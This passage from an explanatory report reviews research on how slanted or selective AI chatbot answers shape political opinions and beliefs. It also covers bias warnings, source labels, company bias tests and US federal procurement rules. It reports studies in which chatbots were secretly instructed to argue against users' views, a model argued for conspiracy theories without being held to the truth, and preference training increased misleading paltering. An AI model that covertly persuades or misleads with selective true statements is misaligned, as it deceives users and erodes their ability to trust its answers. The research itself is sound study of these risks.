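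Readers gave the emotional balanced version the highest bias rating. Khatiwada and colleagues connect this with the *hostile media effect*, in which people with strong views see even balanced coverage as biased against their side because it includes arguments they reject. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is real, a reader's sense of bias would be a poor guide to what an article leaves out.

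This study is weak evidence that readers fail to notice one-sidedness. The readers rated every version, including the original, as fairly biased, fairly imbalanced and fairly trustworthy, which suggests that many of them gave similar scores to everything. The study was also too small to detect anything less than a medium-sized effect, and it used a single article.

The one-sided versions may also not have been very one-sided. The researchers measured how evenly each version's sentences were split among supporting, opposing and neutral, on a scale where a perfectly even split scores 1.58. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions 1.30 and 1.22. The three experts who reviewed the rewrites also disagreed about how clearly the framing had changed in this article.

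One result counts slightly against the idea that a comparison helps readers see slant. After the first ratings, the researchers revealed that AI had altered the article, showed readers the original and asked them to rate the altered version again. The bias rating of the neutral one-sided version fell from 5.02 to 4.96 and that of the emotional one-sided version from 5.16 to 4.91, even though readers could now check what each had left out. Trust in the altered articles fell by about a quarter of a point on average, although the paper's abstract says that disclosure improved it. These readers barely changed their ratings in response to anything, so the result is weak evidence against an explanation that fits the larger study well.

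### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

Fisher's study could not establish whether awareness of bias protects people, because the researchers did not control who became aware of it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave randomly chosen people a warning about bias. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three messages with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without fabricating evidence.

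Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data had a liberal skew if they were Republicans, or a conservative skew if they were Democrats. For half of this last group, the researchers strengthened the warning with facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

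Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the simpler partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The margins of error are wide, with a range of 16% to 40% for the stronger warning. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. The general warning about AI bias had no detectable effect.

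The strong warning made people argue more. Their messages were longer and contained more objections, but were not more dismissive. People seem to have treated the chatbot as an opponent worth debating. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's study is better evidence than Fisher's that awareness of bias can reduce a chatbot's influence, because its sample was larger and its warnings were randomly assigned. The two results may be compatible. Fisher's participants were asked at the end whether the chatbot had been biased "in any way", and some who said yes may have decided this only when they read the question. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants knew beforehand which party the chatbot supposedly opposed. Their general warning had no effect, so a vague awareness that AI can be biased may offer little protection. Even the strongest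 warning left almost three-quarters of the chatbot's influence intact.

All four groups talked to the same model with the same instructions, yet the warnings made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to say it was biased against their party. The warnings were therefore not protecting anyone from a slanted chatbot, and a reader's belief that a chatbot is slanted is weak evidence that it is. In this experiment, that belief also made people less willing to accept what the researchers regarded as accurate corrections. A politician who convinces supporters that a chatbot is hostile could likewise make them less willing to accept its accurate answers about an election.

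The strong warning was itself an example of selective distortion. The researchers used only true statements and genuine photographs, and created opposite impressions of the same executive by choosing different ones for each party.

### Telling errors from framing

None of these experiments varied factual accuracy and framing independently, so they can't show how well readers detect each. Fisher and colleagues varied only the chatbot's politics, though they asked participants both whether it was biased and how many of its comments seemed incorrect. Khatiwada's team varied tone and balance while trying to keep the facts the same.

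Such an experiment could use the four invented answers about the early voting law, each either accurate or wrong and either neutral or slanted. Researchers would show each reader one answer, then ask whether any statement was false, whether the answer favoured a side, and whether the total hours for early voting had gone up or down.

The question about hours matters most, because it would show whether the answer had left the reader with a false belief. A reader of the accurate but slanted answer about the four lost days could notice that it favours the law's opponents, correctly say that it contains no false statement, and still believe that the total hours went down.

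## What framed answers do to people's opinions

A slanted answer can change a reader's opinion without creating a false belief, and the reverse is also possible. Most experiments on slanted answers measure only opinions, so they can show that framing persuades people but rarely that it misinforms them.

A change of opinion is not by itself evidence of misinformation, since people also change their minds for good reasons. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with six language models moved participants' views on a 0-to-10 scale by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. The shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue using balanced material.

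### Two historical events in four versions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer to an ordinary request for facts can shift opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 campaign by student groups in the Third World Liberation Front for courses on the history and cultures of students of colour, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

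The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it liberal or conservative answers to survey questions on political issues, then asked for the summary.

Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether a curriculum should advance social justice. The researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

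| Version | Average opinion | Cohen's *d* against Wikipedia | More liberal than a Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | 46% |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The last column expresses *d* as the chance that a randomly picked reader of the version is more liberal than a randomly picked reader of Wikipedia, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. With no effect, this chance would be 50%.

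The default summary's effect averages a tenth of a step, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step, for example from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal". The liberal summary's effect is equivalent to one reader in five moving one step. Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is.

The default effect matters most for everyday use, because nobody asked for a slant, but it also has the weakest evidence. The default summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. This may be only because smaller groups give less precise estimates. However, a further statistical test gave moderate support for no effect in each group, whereas an overall effect requires an effect in at least one of them. With about 480 readers per version,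 the plausible range for the default effect runs from almost nothing to nearly twice the reported size.

The liberal summary moved all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own lean, making the text less effective.

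The team chose Wikipedia as the comparison because people commonly consult it, not as a neutral standard. They wrote in a companion paper that they do not believe any source can be unbiased. GPT-4o's default summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this result doesn't show which source gave the fairer account.

The AI summaries also had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which could affect opinions by itself. Comparing the liberal summary with the conservative one largely avoids both problems, since the same model wrote them. Readers of the two summaries ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This gap is the study's best evidence that framing can change opinions.

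Two events are a narrow basis for a general claim, particularly as both were campaigns associated with the left. A sympathetic account of a strike will tend to favour liberal views, while a sympathetic account of a tax revolt might favour conservative ones. The researchers found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests, leaned liberal, but they did not test how those summaries affected readers.

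### More facts remembered, opinions still moved

The companion paper, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), reports a factual quiz from what appears to be the same experiment. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each event. The researchers chose questions that a reader could answer from any of the four versions.

Readers of the default AI summaries remembered more than readers of Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48). If one reader were picked at random from each group, the AI reader would remember more about 63% of the time. Readers of the slanted summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia readers, and those who read the conservative version remembered the most by a small margin. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference.

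A smaller experiment with 193 people compared a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike with a blog post by experts and found an advantage of the same size. Its design favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had given it the quiz questions and answers so that its summary would cover them. The larger experiment did not have this flaw.

A slanted summary can therefore leave people knowing more facts while also shifting their opinions. A developer who judged summaries only by readers' quiz scores would rate the slanted versions above Wikipedia. But the quiz covered only facts that every version contained, so it could not detect false conclusions readers drew from what a version left out. Readers also took the quiz right after reading, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

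### One-sided summaries on a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied the summaries that now appear alongside search results. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary of the results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

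People who saw the benefit summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary (*d* = 0.25), and those who saw the harm summary rated it 0.40 points less favourably (*d* = −0.27). These effects are about as large as that of the liberal history summary. Harm summaries also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while benefit summaries had no significant effect on either.

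Placement made a smaller difference. A harm summary at the top of the page lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than the same summary in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant. Placement did not significantly affect intentions or policy views.

The control page had no summary, so comparing it with the other pages mixes the effect of slant with the effect of having a summary. The summaries contained no facts beyond those in the results, but they repeated some of them in an easier form, and repetition may persuade people by itself. A group with a balanced summary would have separated the two effects. The best available comparison is between the benefit and harm groups, which read summaries of the same length drawn from the same results. They ended up 0.77 points apart, so the choice of facts to repeat mattered.

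It is harder to tell how many of these people acquired a false belief. The attitude score averages ratings from bad to good, foolish to wise, and harmful to beneficial. The last rating is close to a factual question, because someone who reads only about raw milk's supposed benefits and decides it is beneficial may be wrong about its effects on health. The combined score can't separate a mistaken belief like this from a change in values. Some of the pages also contained false information, which the researchers corrected afterwards, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of summaries that were true but selective.

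### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in these experiments, like the shoppers who read flattering summaries of product reviews, read slanted text because researchers gave it to them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

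After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For one group of 1,422, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

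| Average movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for or against paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The first two rows combine three questions and are more precise. On that combined measure, the covert effect was just statistically significant.

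The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade, while some people in the covert group had last read an argument weeks earlier. The 21 points are therefore best read as a peak. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first covert effect was so small.

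Much of the difference arose because participants seldom encountered the covert argument. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to create more openings. In Fisher's experiment, by contrast, participants had to discuss topics the researchers chose.

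The covert argument had a small overall effect partly because it rarely appeared. Among people who received it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The open chatbot persuaded participants far more than the covert one, although they rated it as far more biased.

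The experiment tested brief arguments inserted into conversations about other topics, whereas a model with a default lean gives a slanted answer whenever someone asks about politics. Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite suggest that such questions are fairly common. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, though only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting.

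A preliminary test by the same team came closer to this situation. In July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With one randomly chosen group, it argued that social media is good for mental health and did not volunteer any harms. With the other, it gave roughly equal weight to benefits and harms. This comparison isolates one-sidedness better than Xu's because both groups received an answer. Across five questions, the one-sided chatbot moved people 0.17 standard deviations towards a favourable view of social media. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, no longer significant, after about nine weeks.

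### Whether small effects accumulate

Velez and colleagues found no sign that a slant too weak to matter in one answer adds up over months of use, as people who worry about slanted chatbots often argue it could. They asked participants about basic income every week, and the estimated effect stayed close to zero without rising. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities for persuasion would come up. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

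These results rule out a large build-up, but a small one could have gone undetected. People in the covert group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. If every such conversation had added the same amount, the most exposed third would have moved by about 0.053 and the least exposed third by about 0.022. That difference of about 0.03 is smaller than the margin of error for a third of the sample, which is about 0.06. By this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, the experiment was too small to detect a build-up at that rate.

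The experiment also involved little repetition. Over the eight weeks, most people in the covert group received one or two short arguments, or none. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has few chances to slip a chosen topic into ordinary conversations, but much weaker evidence about how a slanted chatbot would affect someone who asks it about politics every day for a year.

Whether repeated slant adds up depends partly on how quickly each effect fades. If each exposure moves opinion by *e*, and a share *r* of the effect remains when the next exposure comes, the total approaches a ceiling:

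maximum shift = *e* / (1 − *r*)

In the social media test, *e* was 0.17 and about 58% of the effect remained after three weeks. If people had the same conversation every three weeks and it always worked as well as the first time, the effect would level off at about 0.41 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the effect of one conversation. Effects can therefore build up moderately even when they fade. But an argument may well lose some of its force after someone has heard it many times, which would lower this limit.

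The effect of the covert argument may have faded faster. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within 24 hours of the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the week before the survey, and 0.034 among everyone. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results, and people who talk about money and work just before a survey may differ from others.

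A slanted chatbot could also gain influence over time if people came to trust it because it had given them good answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether trust builds this way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five questions on science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

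Trust in these experiments tended to be high from the start rather than building gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If trust works the same way in political conversations, months of good service may add little to a chatbot's influence, but people will also have little reason to become more sceptical, because nobody tells them after a conversation about immigration which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues ran each experiment in a single session, so they could not observe trust over weeks.

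Small effects can also add up across people. A shift of one percentage point among a million voters is 10,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But their chatbot argued against each person's view, so supporters and opponents of basic income moved in opposite directions. A chatbot with a consistent lean could affect a vote because it would push everyone the same way.

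### When the outcome is a belief about facts

One factual question in the social media test asked whether scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health. The one-sided chatbot lowered people's agreement that they do by 0.19 standard deviations, and about 0.1 of the difference remained eight weeks later. The chatbot's selective account changed what people believed about the state of the evidence, so it may have misinformed them as well as persuaded them.

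It is less clear that the new belief was false. The balanced chatbot's instructions described the research as mixed. If that is right, "scientists agree" overstates the case against social media, and the one-sided chatbot may have moved people closer to the truth by leaving out the harms. The researchers did not register this test in advance, and they asked five questions in each of seven surveys, so the result on any one question is weak evidence.

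He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used headlines known to be true or false, which makes false beliefs easier to identify. They built two fact-checking chatbots with GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was told to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same for the right. In two experiments with 705 Americans in all, participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated the headline again. The chatbots were supposed to start every answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

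| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it worsened people's judgments about as much as a correct verdict improved them. People were harder to convince that a false headline was true. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline, so they improved most of the judgments people made with them. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from thinking about a headline again.

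The chatbot's politics made little difference to whether people accepted its verdict. The main exception came in the first experiment, where trust in true headlines that favoured the other side rose less if the user saw the chatbot as politically distant. In the second experiment, where people could choose their chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. This preference could reinforce false beliefs if each chatbot's errors favoured its own side, but the main results do not show which party the wrong verdicts helped.

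This experiment provides more evidence about errors than about framing, because a wrong verdict is a false statement. The slanted sources and tone did limited harm partly because both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which helped keep their verdicts accurate. A commercial chatbot may have no such rule and may not give a verdict at all.

Costello's conspiracy experiments also measured beliefs that were mostly false, and they tested whether a correction could reverse the effect on those beliefs. GPT-4o first argued for a conspiracy theory without any requirement to be truthful. In a second conversation, it told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Costello and colleagues report that belief then fell by 15.4 points on the 100-point scale, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. Correcting a belief produced by a one-sided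 selection of true facts would require supplying the missing facts instead of rebutting false claims, and the experiment did not test whether that works as well.

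## What reduces the problem, and at what cost

Most remedies try to prevent false beliefs rather than correct them later, either by changing what the model writes or by giving the reader more information. Remedies that reduce factual errors do little about selective distortion, and some that make answers seem less slanted can also make them less accurate.

### Abstaining when the model is unsure

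A model that admits it doesn't know how a senator voted avoids a guess that might favour one party. Developers can encourage this through the way they score answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the model must be more than 75% likely to be right.

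A model that withholds uncertain answers also withholds some correct ones. In *Directional Hallucinations*, uncertainty predicted errors only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. Mistral made up 14% of its sentences. At that rate, if the risk scores of made-up sentences and those supported by the source followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that removed half the made-up sentences would remove about 70 of them in every 1,000 sentences, along with nearly 120 supported ones. A better measure of uncertainty would remove fewer supported sentences for each made-up one.

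Abstaining can also be politically uneven. If a model has less information about one party's candidates, the same cut-off will make it abstain more often on questions about them. Abstaining also does not prevent selective distortion. A model can be fully confident in every fact in the campaign's minimum-wage summary and still bury the fact that small employers have no exemption.

A chatbot can also answer and show how confident it is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,151 people, using right and wrong answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some participants saw a confidence label or percentage, some saw information about sources, and some saw no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Chatbot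 users often never find out whether an answer is right, so the small initial effect is the one that matters to them.

The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its work. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages made people accept fewer wrong answers from AI but also reject more correct ones. None of their own questions were political, and readers may dismiss a low-confidence answer more readily when it contradicts their party.

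### Instructions to be neutral

In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, telling a model to take a neutral stance made its answers seem less slanted, partly because the model added words such as "complex" and "balance". Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure users' perceptions and adjust their models to earn broader trust. This would be cheap, but it would reward models for the impression they make on users. Preference training does the same, and *Machine Bullshit* found that it increased both users' satisfaction and paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

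Developers also give models more detailed instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt that tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. During training, Anthropic also rewards Claude for certain traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

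Replacing loaded terms directly addresses one form of selective distortion. Anthropic's instructions also require accuracy, which can conflict with neutral wording because a plainly accurate answer may sound partisan.

To reduce selective distortion, an instruction would have to cover evidence as well as tone. For example, it could tell the model to include the fact most likely to change the reader's conclusion, which in the early voting case would be the total number of hours. The neutrality study did not test an instruction like this.

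### Labels on sources

The experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison suggests that a warning about a chatbot's politics can make people reject its accurate answers. A label on a source is more specific. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) extended its paid browser add-on to ChatGPT and Gemini, where it shows a trust score from 0 to 100 beside each news source the chatbot cites. When ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state news agency, the add-on showed a score of 15 and a recommendation of "maximum caution". Readers can open a longer report on the outlet.

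The best evidence on these labels predates chatbots. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of Americans received an incentive to install NewsGuard's add-on, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. After about three weeks, the researchers surveyed 3,337 people and examined the browsing records of 968. The labels had no detectable effect on the quality of the news people read or on their belief in popular false stories. The survey was large enough to rule out effects on belief as small as 0.07 standard deviations.

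The labels may have helped the tenth of participants who started with the least reliable news. The average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and 8.6% in the two weeks after they stopped. But Aslett and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the group had only about 97 people.

The average effect was weak partly because more than 65% of the people tracked had not visited any unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment, so they had little to improve. Labels could matter more in chatbots, which choose the sources themselves and often cite partisan lookalike sites. However, readers see a label only after the chatbot has combined its sources into an answer, and they can't easily tell what each source contributed. According to Novaknown, 13 of the 168 answers in NewsGuard's audit (7.7%) named a partisan site as the only source in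 the text itself.

Labels also lag behind new sites such as the Alaska Independent, because someone has to review each site. They don't measure one-sidedness either. In the 2020 experiment, for example, CNN and Fox News both had green shields.

Labels on individual claims can have stronger effects. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people rated headlines that carried ChatGPT's verdict, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Readers' politics changed how much they followed the verdict, but according to the published statistics, the verdict alone explained about 60 times as much of the variation in ratings as its interaction with politics. Whether such strong labels help or do harm would depend on whether they are right, and a verdict of "accurate" on the sentence about the four lost days would make a misleading statement more convincing.

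A chatbot can also exclude poor sources instead of labelling them. For example, the chatbot that NewsGuard launched in June 2026 uses only 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted. This should keep out falsehoods and slanted stories from other sites, but it may leave the chatbot with little to say about a local race that few established outlets cover.

### Answers that present several viewpoints

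A model can try to represent every reasonable view instead of looking for a neutral one. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well eight models do this. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that public debate treats as reasonable. For each question, the researchers calculated:

coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / viewpoints in the Overton window

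A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it. For example, participants held six views on gun control. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would have an unweighted coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66.

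The study recruited 1,208 Americans. Each answered, in their own words, three of 60 questions about values, rated how well each model's answer represented their view, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a viewpoint as represented if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, averaging 0.39. A model that satisfied only one group on each question would score 0.169, or about one viewpoint in six, so a typical answer represented two or three of the six. Even if each group could pick the best of the eight answers, the score would be only 0.687. On the weighted measure, the models averaged 0.48, slightly below the 0.524 that a model would get by satisfying only the largest group each time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may rate the same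 answer quite differently, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

Covering more views may make a model seem more slanted. On the 15 questions that the study shared with Westwood's, readers tended to see models with higher OvertonScores as further from neutral (correlation −0.41). The researchers note that a single centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. But the comparison covers only seven models, so a correlation of this size could easily be chance.

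Presenting more viewpoints directly addresses answers that omit one side's arguments. It does not correct false statements, and it can still leave out facts. An answer about the minimum wage could represent the views of workers, employers and customers without mentioning that small firms get no exemption. Adding viewpoints also makes answers longer, which doesn't help a reader who only wants to know when the polls close.

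### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published automated tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that presents a model with the same topic in five wordings, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral wording is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a charged one begins with the statement that the country "is being invaded". Anthropic's test uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue for a party's healthcare policy and one to argue for its rival's.

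| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Criteria | Dismissing the user's view; amplifying the user's stance; stating political opinions as the model's own; one-sided coverage; unjustified refusal | Equally helpful answers to both requests; acknowledging opposing views; refusal |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
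| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | Share of answers or pairs that meet each criterion |

The worst bias scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions produced the most. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to show ideal objectivity, did not score zero.

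OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If politics came up as often as it does in American conversations with Claude (5.75%), fewer than about one in 575 political responses would show bias.

On Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic found that system prompts can change the results appreciably, so GPT-5 in particular might have scored higher in normal use. Newer models have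 since come out.

Each company used its own model as the grader, and that model may favour its own idea of a good answer. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Graders that agree can still miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

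Neither test separately measures factual accuracy. An invented fact that favours one side might lower a score if the grader noticed it, but an answer with invented facts on both sides could score well. OpenAI also left out behaviour that depends on web search, so its test would not detect a chatbot's reliance on a partisan site posing as a local newspaper.

OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage comes closest to detecting selective distortion. OpenAI recognises that an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct". But the grader must be able to identify what is missing, and the measure exempts answers to users who ask for one side. The campaign's minimum-wage summary would probably be exempt, although the voters who read it did not request it.

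Anthropic's comparison of pairs can miss selective distortion for a different reason. Suppose one user asks for the case that the early voting law restricts voting, and another asks for the case that it expands voting. The first answer mentions only the four lost days, and the second mentions only the eight extra hours. The answers are equally detailed and helpful, so the pair could pass as even-handed even though each answer is misleading. Anthropic's measure of whether answers acknowledge opposing views might catch this, but for every model whose figure Anthropic reports, most answers acknowledged none.

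Outside tests can produce much worse results than the companies' own. Bloomberg Government reported that Forum AI's study found a 90% failure rate for election answers. This does not contradict the companies' results, because the rate includes wrong facts and weak sources, which the companies' tests mostly do not measure.

### The US federal requirement

When Anthropic published its test, the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against what it calls "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. On 23 July 2025, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14319, which sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. According to the official text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), they are:

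- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

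The order covers government purchases, not the chatbots that companies sell to the public, though a developer may prefer to build one model for both. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the system.

The rule on built-in judgments forbids only those that a developer adds intentionally, so it would not cover latent bias that a model absorbs from its training text. It also allows prompted bias when the user asks for it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. That would have exposed the instructions behind Grok's changes in 2025, but it would reveal little about bias from training.

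In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They were to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Agencies must at least request the developer's usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of political prompts, as Anthropic's does. The guidance sets no minimum score for models and drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle.

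The guidance remains in force until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office changes that date. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the guidance's requirements on to contracting staff in May 2026. The Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied contract templates in a memo of 20 October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose softer wording. Technology companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in its draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops that term, along with the ban on partisan judgments, and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government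 may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### The dispute over neutrality

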